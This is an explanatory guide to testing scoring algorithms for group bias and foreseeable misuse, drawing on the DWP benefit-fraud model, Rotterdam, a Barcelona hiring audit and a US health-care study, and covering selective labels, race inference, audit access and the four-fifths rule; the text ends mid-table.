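# Testing Algorithms for Bias and Anticipating Their Misuse

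## What algorithmic bias and misuse are

Algorithmic bias is an unfair, systematic difference in how a computer system's outputs affect different groups of people, such as men and women or citizens and foreigners. People disagree, often sharply, about which differences are unfair. Algorithmic misuse is the harmful use of a system for a purpose its maker did not intend. Both matter most where software scores or ranks people, such as job and loan applicants, defendants, patients and people on benefits. Language models and image generators raise the same concerns because organisations use them for some of the same decisions and anyone can use them to produce text and pictures about a group.

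Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system that shows both problems. People who apply for Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the department has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to flag requests that may be fraudulent. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier that learned from the outcomes of past requests and uses live claim data to estimate the probability of fraud. An employee approves or declines each request that the model marks as high risk, without seeing the score or knowing that the model picked the case.

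The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) tests whether the model treats groups unequally when staff use it exactly as the department intended. It covers the year to March 2025 and gives each group's likelihood relative to a comparison group, so 1 means parity. A referral counts as correct if the employee then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
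|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Misuse is a separate problem, and comparing rates across groups does not show who could misuse the model. A fraud ring could submit trial requests to learn which ones pass. An official could use the scores to decide whose immigration status to check. Neither requires a fault in the model. The department withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the scale of its use under the law-enforcement exemption of the Freedom of Information Act. Withholding these details makes the model harder for a fraud ring to exploit, but also harder for outsiders to test for bias.

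### Reproducing, amplifying and introducing a bias

Suppose caseworkers working without software checked 10 of every 100 claims from group A and 15 of every 100 from group B, and their agency then trained a model on those decisions. If the model also picks 10 and 15, it reproduces the bias, because the disparity in its outputs is about the size of the one it learned from. If it picks 10 and 20, it amplifies the bias, because group B's claims are now twice as likely to be checked as group A's, up from one and a half times. Now suppose the caseworkers had checked 12 of every 100 claims whether people applied by phone or online. If the model picks 18 of every 100 phone claims and 12 of every 100 online claims, it introduces a bias the caseworkers didn't have.

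Whether a model amplifies a disparity depends on the baseline. Suppose caseworkers flagged 10 of every 100 claims from group A and 15 of every 100 from group B, but a thorough investigation of every claim would have found fraud in 10 and 12. A model that flags 10 and 15 reproduces the caseworkers' disparity but amplifies the real one. The answer also depends on how the disparity is measured. Compared with the caseworkers, a model that flags 4 and 7 narrows the gap from five percentage points to three but raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.75.

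The conclusion drawn from the British figures depends on the baseline. Before the model, DWP required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Compared with that system, the 2.27 for non-UK nationals is a new disparity, because everyone used to face the check, though most people of every nationality now avoid it. The same figure looks roughly proportionate when measured against what staff went on to refuse. The fairness assessment does not compare the model with caseworkers choosing cases on their own, so it cannot show whether the model amplifies their habits.

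*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that language models reproduce human biases, amplify them, and introduce new ones. For amplification, it cites studies that found larger biases in models than in the training data and in the humans who produced it, which are two different baselines. The evidence for new biases is less ambiguous. In one set of selection tasks, models developed preferences among novel social groups even though the researchers had controlled for candidate quality, and no existing prejudice about those groups could explain the preferences. The paper is a short commentary that argues a case, and one of its authors owns equity in a company that works on debiasing models.

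### Where bias enters

The most familiar source of bias is past decisions. The Advances model learned from the outcomes of earlier requests, so if staff used to refuse foreigners more readily on the same evidence, the model has learned to predict more refusals for them. In Rotterdam, staff judgments entered the model directly. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that the Dutch city's welfare-fraud model processed 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. From 2017 to 2021, officials used the resulting score, between 0 and 1, to rank every benefit recipient in the city, and referred the top 10 percent for investigation. A caseworker's impression of someone could therefore affect a seemingly objective score years later.

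Data can also be unrepresentative even when every record is accurate. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI Social welfare Funders Briefing* (2025), drawing on the same newsroom's work in the Netherlands, describes a risk score that relied on limited, crude data about people whom the authorities had already investigated, so anyone who had escaped investigation was missing. Having too little data about a group can also cause harm. In the British figures, claimants aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were about a quarter as likely to be correct. They made up 0.1 percent of the data, and DWP advises caution with a sample that small. One plausible explanation, which the department does not offer, is that the model was trained on so few of these claims that it scored them as suspicious because they were unusual.

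The choice of target, which is what the model learns to predict, also matters. No database contains fraud itself. The Advances data contain the recorded outcome of a request, which serves as a proxy, or stand-in, for fraud. An agency that trained its model on pounds overpaid instead would get a different ranking, possibly with different groups near the top.

The model itself can add to the disparity. It can infer group membership from other inputs, such as language skills, which are a strong clue to where someone grew up, so deleting the sensitive column does not remove the information. A cutoff can also turn small differences into large ones. If one group's scores are slightly higher on average and the agency flags only the very highest scores, that group can make up a much larger share of the flagged list than its average would suggest.

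Bias can also arise after developers finish a system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, states in its preamble that harmful biases can result from the actions of the organisations that use a system. These organisations choose the cutoff, which cases to score and what staff see. DWP hides the risk rating from its employees and mixes in control cases for this reason. Hiring experiments cited by Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest the precaution is sensible. Participants paired with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was blatant.

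Feedback can perpetuate a model's bias. Staff check the people the model flags and find some fraud, and the results go into the data for the next version, while fraud among people it didn't flag remains undetected. DWP guards against this by sending staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcome

Unequal treatment occurs when a person's group changes the decision in an otherwise identical case. Unequal outcome occurs when groups fare differently overall, whatever the cause. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact.

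The Advances model appears to produce unequal outcomes by nationality without using nationality as an input. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into complaints about the model and took no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). IMA officials had seen classified DWP material and were satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. Yet non-UK nationals are referred 2.27 times as often, so other inputs must account for the difference.

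DWP assesses fairness by asking whether a group with a higher referral rate also has a higher rate of correct referrals. It rejects equal referral rates as the test because, it argues, fraud risk varies across types of claim, and fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests may resemble the honest requests of some group. The assessment is inconsistent on nationality. It describes the accuracy of referrals as equivalent in one place, but elsewhere lists non-UK nationals among the groups whose results warrant retraining the model.

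Campaigners see the disparities as discrimination. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* names older people, people with disabilities and people of certain nationalities as the victims, and Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". The 2024–25 figures support the claims about age and nationality. They suggest the opposite for disability, since claimants who reported an illness were referred far less often, though a reported illness is only a rough guide to disability.

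Part of the disagreement is about values. One side holds that similar requests should be handled alike, and that a ministry would have to take nationality into account to even out referral rates by nationality. The campaigners on the other side hold that honest foreigners should not bear a burden because of other people's fraud. Arithmetic supports the campaigners on the size of that burden. If a group's requests are 2.27 times as likely to be referred, and the referrals are no more often correct, then the share of its requests that staff check needlessly is at least 2.27 times as high.

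The rest of the dispute is about facts, including how much a needless check harms the person checked. DWP reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that staff later approved. That figure excludes everyone whom staff refused. Because a referral counts as "correct" when staff refuse the request, an honest person wrongly refused counts as a success for the model.

The two sides have little to dispute about claimants aged 55 to 65, whom the model refers 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. Referrals of the older group are little more than half as likely to be correct. The department conceded that the model was working less well than expected and promised to retrain it, but still judged concerns about discrimination "minimal".

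### From malfunction to malicious use

A benefit score can do harm even if nobody misuses it. If a software fault garbles dates of birth and the model flags every pensioner, that is a malfunction. If an overworked employee treats each referral as proof of guilt, that is careless use. If another agency asks for the scores to decide whose home to visit, that is misuse, and anyone who has worked in a large administration could have foreseen it. If an official runs the score on a political opponent's district to cause trouble there, that is malicious use. Intent is separate from foreseeability, and plenty of malicious use is foreseeable.

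The EU's AI Act has the most exact definitions available, though it does not govern a British ministry's handling of British claims. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. The intended purpose is the use the provider means the system for, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems.

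Whether a use counts as misuse therefore depends on the purpose stated in the provider's own materials. If a vendor advertises a tool for tracking welfare claimants, tracking is its intended purpose, and a deployer who tracks them is not misusing it, however much harm follows. The distinction also limits the provider's responsibility. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) interprets the Act as holding providers responsible only for reasonably foreseeable applications, while deployers of high-risk systems must keep to the intended purpose. Foreseeable use can still be broad. In its new ban on non-consensual AI-made intimate images, the European Union includes getting round a system's safeguards if that takes no significant technical modification.

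*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adapts the Act's terms for classifying real cases. Under its coding rules, a case counts as misuse if someone used the system to cause harm outside its purpose, even if the system worked as designed. Coders record whether the deployer, a user or a third party did so, but they do not judge whether the misuse was foreseeable, which is left as a legal question. Coders are also warned not to copy a system's purpose from incident databases, which in misuse cases often list the misuser's aim instead.

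A body that is both provider and deployer, as DWP is with its in-house model, can change the model's purpose itself. Function creep is the gradual extension of a system or its data to purposes nobody approved. Amnesty International's Hellen Mukiri-Smith, quoted by the European AI & Society Fund, accuses Danish authorities looking for benefit fraud of "enabling and expanding digitised mass surveillance". In Britain, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing AI to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all decisions. A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, broken down by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which gave no breakdown and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims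 "directly for fraud investigation". The report and the reply can both be true, since a review is not an investigation and staff make the decisions in between. Using the Advances scores in those reviews without fresh approval would be function creep, but building a new model for them is not.

### Why the two inquiries belong together

Specialists tend to treat bias and misuse separately. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It leaves bias, which the 2025 edition covered, to other assessments. That division is reasonable for a report on the most advanced models, but it misses two cases when applied to a system that scores people.

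Bias in a system can be deliberate. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individuals, which statisticians call predictive multiplicity. An official who wants fewer migrants on the rolls can pick the model that refers migrants most often and defend the choice by citing its accuracy. A bias test would detect the disparity, but only asking about motive and opportunity would reveal the reason for it.

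A fair system can also be used to target a group unfairly. For example, in a city with 90,000 people in the majority and 10,000 in a minority, a model that flags 5 percent of each group would send 4,500 majority members and 500 minority members for checks if it were run on everyone. Running it only in the districts where the minority lives would send the same 500 and hardly anyone else. The model is the same in both cases, and flag rates among the people it scored would still be equal across the two groups.

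### Terms

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Protected attribute | A characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment |
| Selection rate | The share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome (in a fraud check, those left alone) |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group |
| Adverse impact | A disparity in selection rates large enough, and statistically firm enough, to draw legal scrutiny in the United States |
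| Base rate | The share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true |
| False positive rate | Among people for whom the predicted outcome is not true, the share the algorithm wrongly flags |
| Calibration | The property that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group |
| Matched-pair test | A test that submits cases identical except for a signal of group membership and compares the outputs |
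| Audit | A structured examination of a system against stated criteria, by its owner or by an outsider |
| Marginal risk | The harm a system adds beyond what people could already do without it |

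## Setting up a bias test: the decision, the target, the groups and the data

Before calculating any rates, a tester has to choose which decision to examine, what the model should predict, which groups to compare and how much of the system to inspect. Changing any one of these choices can reverse the test's result.

### Which decision to test

A tester can examine a model's scores, the cutoff that turns scores into flags, or the whole process around them. For Britain's Advances model, a tester could compare the average risk scores of UK and non-UK nationals, the share of each group that the model refers to staff, or the share that ends up without an advance. Testing a single step can miss a disparity that builds up over several. If women pass each of three steps at 90 percent of the men's rate, they get through all three at 73 percent of the men's rate.

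Testing only the end result can also mislead, as an audit of Barcelona's public employment service found. Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, uses a commercial search platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. The process has seven stages: (1) an employer submits a vacancy, (2) the agency assigns it to an analyst, (3) the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, (4) the analyst searches the platform, (5) the platform returns matching profiles, (6) the analyst picks a shortlist, and (7) the employer interviews and hires. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

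Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shortlists show clear gaps between men and women, mostly for better jobs and older candidates.

| Candidates or vacancies | Women's shortlisting rate | Men's shortlisting rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
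| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

American practitioners treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The minimum salaries of the vacancies matched with women also averaged €1,147 less than those of the vacancies matched with men, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors.

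Both sets of results have weaknesses. Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect outcomes after it hands over a shortlist, so its count of hires may be incomplete. The data contain nothing on skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women. One person can also appear in many records, so standard significance tests, which assume independent records, make the gaps look more certain than they are.

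The audit also could not establish the cause. The vendor did not share its matching and ranking logic with the agency or the auditors. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody records which filters they use, which keywords they choose or which profiles a search leaves out. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 percent of matched candidates but only 14.6 percent of shortlisted ones. Analysts make the shortlists, so their choices are an obvious possible cause of the drop, but the platform's ranking or differences in experience could also explain it.

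The period an audit covers can also change its conclusion. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Both rates roughly halved, from about 18 to 9 percent, which alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. Women's chances relative to men's therefore improved too, but it is unclear from the records whether analysts became fairer or the applicants changed. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies need continuous monitoring. The figures support this conclusion, though it also suits Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, which carries out audits.

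### What the model predicts

A model can predict its target accurately for every group and still be biased if the target is a poor proxy for what the decision is meant to achieve. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the model's scores, inputs and target, along with later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

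At the 97th percentile of the model's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The model did not use race as an input. It predicted medical costs, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases as likely reasons. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick White patient.

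An ordinary accuracy check misses this fault because it compares the predictions with the same flawed target. The model was well calibrated for cost: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared scores with diagnosed illness. Diagnoses also depend on access to doctors, so the researchers checked blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

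Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. For each model, the table covers the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black share of this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
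| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7 percent. A more widely quoted figure from the study, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses to replace healthier White patients with sicker Black ones. No developer has that information in advance, so 26.7 percent is the better guide to what a new model could achieve.

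A hospital that wanted only to save money could defend cost as a target, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. But the evidence on such programmes suggests that they mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. To check a target, a tester has to write down what the decision is for, find a measure of that purpose other than the one the developer used, and use it to compare people from different groups to whom the algorithm gave the same score.

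Human review did little to correct the fault. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band, and the difference could easily be chance. Changing the target worked much better. The manufacturer confirmed the disparity in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a new target that combined health with cost reduced it by 84 percent.

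### When earlier decisions hide the outcome

Even with a good target, an organisation may know the outcome only for people who received a particular decision. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that the problem also arises in hiring and medical testing. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that child welfare agencies observe some outcomes only in the cases they investigate.

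A model trained on such data predicts outcomes for a narrower group of people than its users suppose. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), users want P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given what they know about a person, X. The model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a human had already let the person through. A bias test on the same data also covers only the people who were let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

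D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls running into this problem while advising a small-loans company. The repayment record showed who was right when loan officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no such record for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved.

This can make an unequal model look fair. Suppose a model would approve 500 applicants from each of two groups. Loan officers had approved 450 of those in group A, of whom 45 defaulted, and 300 of those in group B, of whom 30 defaulted. The observed default rate is 10 percent in both groups. But nobody knows whether the other 50 applicants in group A and 200 in group B would have defaulted. The true rate among all 500 could be from 9 to 19 percent in group A, and from 6 to 46 percent in group B. The test is less informative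 about the group that officers refused more often.

The most direct remedy is to approve or release some people at random, much as DWP sends staff a random sample of requests that its model rated low risk. Lenders can afford a few bad loans, but few courts would release defendants at random. Another approach avoids this by using differences between decision-makers. If a court assigns cases to judges by chance, lenient judges will release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, so their outcomes can be observed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea. It also describes an alternative that treats a case as a true negative if several decision-makers consistently reject such cases. That is risky in a bias test, because if the decision-makers share a prejudice, the data will record their biased rejections as true negatives.

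A randomised trial can help without giving a model control of any decision. In a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour explains, officials decide every case but see the model's advice only in cases chosen at random. Many outcomes remain hidden, but randomisation makes the two sets of cases alike, so the unknown part cancels out and the trial can measure exactly how much the advice changes the officials' overall error. The trial gives only a range for how the model would perform alone. With one group of officials, its width is proportional to the share of people whom the officials refused and the model would have accepted. The method assumes that an outcome depends on the decision and not on who or what made it.

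### Which groups to compare

Protected attributes provide a starting list, but testing them one at a time can hide a disparity. In Barcelona, candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, so a test of age alone would have raised no concern about them. Yet women fared worst relative to men in this same age group.

Combining characteristics quickly produces groups too small to test. Three gender categories, five age bands and three regions of origin make 45 groups, and at the usual 5 percent significance level about two of them would show a gap by chance alone. The Barcelona data contained only 285 records for non-binary candidates, of which 10 (3.51 percent) led to a shortlist, against 11.89 percent for men. The ratio of the two rates is 0.295, and five more shortlisted records would have raised it to 0.44. Errors are also easier to overlook in small groups.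 The audit gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 but reports that 0.077 percent of them reached employers, which is less than one person, so the two figures cannot describe the same group.

Comparing only the people in a dataset also overlooks anyone missing from it. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with an official labour survey and found that people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's labour force, were effectively absent from the platform's records. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed their records while cleaning the data.

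### When group membership is unrecorded

People's own reports are usually the best source of data on group membership, but many leave the question blank. In Barcelona, 24 percent of records had no entry for gender, and people who fear discrimination may be especially likely to skip the question. A tester can instead survey a random sample of applicants and keep the answers away from staff who make decisions. This costs money and needs a large sample. If a group makes up a tenth of 2,000 respondents and 30 percent of its members succeed, the margin of error on that rate is about six percentage points, not counting any error from people who don't respond.

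Some organisations may not ask at all. American law generally bars lenders from collecting race for loans other than mortgages, although it also forbids them to discriminate by race. Regulators and companies therefore often infer race from names and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s living in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

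P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Both usually come from the census. Suppose 60 percent of people with a given surname are White and 40 percent are Black, and an area contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people and 5 in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives a White-to-Black ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 5, or 0.6 to 2.0. A person with that surname who lives in the area therefore has a 77 percent chance of being Black.

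The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. But relatives often live near one another, and *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) finds that such links between surname and address cause systematic errors. Census data adds further errors because it often undercounts minorities and omits many of their rarer surnames, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which applies the method to LinkedIn members, notes that it has also been reported to work less well for younger people.

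*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race to test a version of the method that also uses first names. Of the 433,825 Black voters, the method labelled 65 percent as Black and 32 percent as White. The paper reports an accuracy of 73.9 percent for Black voters, but that is the share of people labelled Black who are Black, so it doesn't measure how many Black voters the method missed.

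Such errors can shrink or inflate a disparity. Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average car-insurance premium for people of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Mislabelling mixes the groups together, which alone would have cut the measured gap to $1.71. But with inferred race, the measured gap was $3.42, probably because the errors depend on where people live. *STRATA* (2025) cites evidence that BISG often classifies minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White, which would leave the people it labels Black concentrated in poorer areas, where premiums may be higher. This example is extreme because both the premiums and the inferred race depend on ZIP code. But *STRATA* also cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43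 percent.

Using the probabilities directly, without assigning each person to a group, does not solve the problem. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimate is biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, location and other recorded factors. This is close to assuming that race matters only through name and address. A tester who has to infer race should therefore check the method on people who have reported their race, ideally from the same pool of applicants, and publish the likely error with the result.

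### What the auditor can inspect

An auditor's access determines whether they can find a disparity, explain it or rule it out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's outputs ("black-box"), to its internal workings ("white-box") and to records of its development and use ("outside-the-box").

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
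|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the cases tested get different results | The cause, and the results for untested cases |
| The model itself | How the model uses its inputs, and which internal features affect the result | Whether the target and training data were suitable |
| Records of development and use | What the target was, where the data came from and how staff used the results | How the model treats new cases, unless the auditor can also run it |

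*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because its outputs are direct evidence of how that system behaves. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is too low. A limited number of queries can reveal a fault but cannot prove that none exists, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model to pass them. Access to the model itself allows stronger conclusions. For example, to check whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics, an auditor could try to read the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If this proves impossible, that is better evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers than a set of similar answers would be. Developers worry that wider access will lead to their models being leaked, so Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work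 on the developer's premises or through an interface that prevents copying.

For systems that score people, records may matter more than the model's internal workings. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity in health care because they knew the target was cost and could link the scores to medical records. The model's internal calculations would not have shown that hospitals spend less on equally sick Black patients.

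But documents alone are weak evidence. An older Brookings analysis, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, compares audits of two companies that sell tools for assessing job candidates. HireVue's auditor read the documentation for one assessment and concluded that the assessment met the legal standard, without independently analysing the data or testing the models. Researchers from Northeastern University examined documents, data and source code for seven models from Pymetrics, and did not tell the company beforehand what they would look for. They also kept the right to publish, though they did not release bias figures for the finished models.

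Even if TalentClue's vendor gave an auditor full access to its ranking system, the auditor could not reconstruct five years of searches in Barcelona, because nobody saved the analysts' keywords and filters. An agency that expects to test for bias has to start recording those choices before the period it wants to test.

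## Comparing how often each group is selected

The simplest bias test compares the share of each group that the system selects. It requires only the number of people considered and the number selected from each group, so a tester can run it without knowing who was qualified or who would have repaid a loan. Because the test does not account for these differences, unequal selection rates do not by themselves prove unfairness.

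### The size of a gap

If k of a group's n applicants succeed, the group's selection rate is s = k ÷ n. Its impact ratio is r = s ÷ s(top), where s(top) is the highest selection rate of any group.

If 60 of 120 men and 32 of 80 women pass a screening test, the rates are 50 and 40 percent and the women's impact ratio is 0.80.

That ratio is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the version published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought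 in an unusual pool of applicants.

The ratio can also hide a large disparity when nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome. Suppose Britain's Advances model flagged 4 percent of UK nationals' requests as needing a fraud check. At 2.27 times that rate, it would flag 9.1 percent of requests from non-UK nationals. But the impact ratio compares the 96 and 90.9 percent that were not flagged, which gives 0.95, close to parity. A tester should therefore calculate the ratio of unfavourable outcomes too.

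### Whether chance could explain it

A tester also has to ask how easily a gap could arise by luck. DCI Consulting Group (2010) names two tests as the most common: the two-sample z-test and Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. The z-test first works out the selection rate for both groups together, p, and then divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect:

p = (k₁ + k₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

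z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 percent of the time. By convention, a gap that large is considered statistically significant.

Size and significance can disagree:

| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 35% | 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.33 to 1.47 |
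| 50% and 48% | 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance. It would need about 85 applicants per group for the same selection rates to be statistically significant. The large employer passes, though its two-point gap is very probably real. Significance tests can't be used to determine whether a gap of that size matters.

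The interval in the last column is often more useful than either verdict because it shows which ratios are compatible with the data. Its limits are the ratio divided by, and multiplied by, e raised to the power 1.96 × √[(1 − s₁)/k₁ + (1 − s₂)/k₂]. For the small employer, the interval runs from a severe disadvantage to a substantial advantage, so 40 applicants are too few to tell whether the group is at a disadvantage.

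Using the four-fifths rule alone produces many errors. If everyone in two groups of 20 has a 50 percent chance of being selected, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46 percent of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule often flags neutral procedures and misses many discriminatory ones. The guidelines suggest that employers with few applicants look at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere, but this helps only if the combined results are comparable.

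### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose an employer uses an algorithm to screen applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 (Black) |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 0.625 (White) |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 114 of 200 | 0.95 (Black) |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and both gaps are statistically significant (z = 4.4 and 3.4). The problem disappears when the two jobs are pooled (z = 0.6), although Black applicants for job 1 were still at a disadvantage.

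Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose an algorithm passes 80 percent of applicants for job 1 and 40 percent for job 2, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 White applicants are considered for job 1 and 80 of 100 Black applicants for job 2, the pooled rates are 72 and 48 percent, a ratio of 0.67. If applicants chose their jobs freely, it would be wrong to blame the algorithm for this gap. But if a recruiter or a matching system steered Black applicants towards job 2, the job-by-job ratios do not show the unfair step. In Barcelona, for instance, women were matched with lower-paid vacancies than men were. A tester should calculate both ratios and find out who decided which job each person was considered for.

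### Four million applications to one vendor

Pooling made a practical difference in the largest study of a hiring algorithm in real use. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics, the assessment company whose models Northeastern University researchers had examined earlier, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

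Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations, following the company's practice. They treated the rest as rejections, because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications and recruiters could not read them all.

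The researchers counted adverse impact only where the ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They found none for any group when they pooled the applications, but they found it in many models when they analyzed each position separately.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact, of those tested | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
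|---|---|---|---|---|
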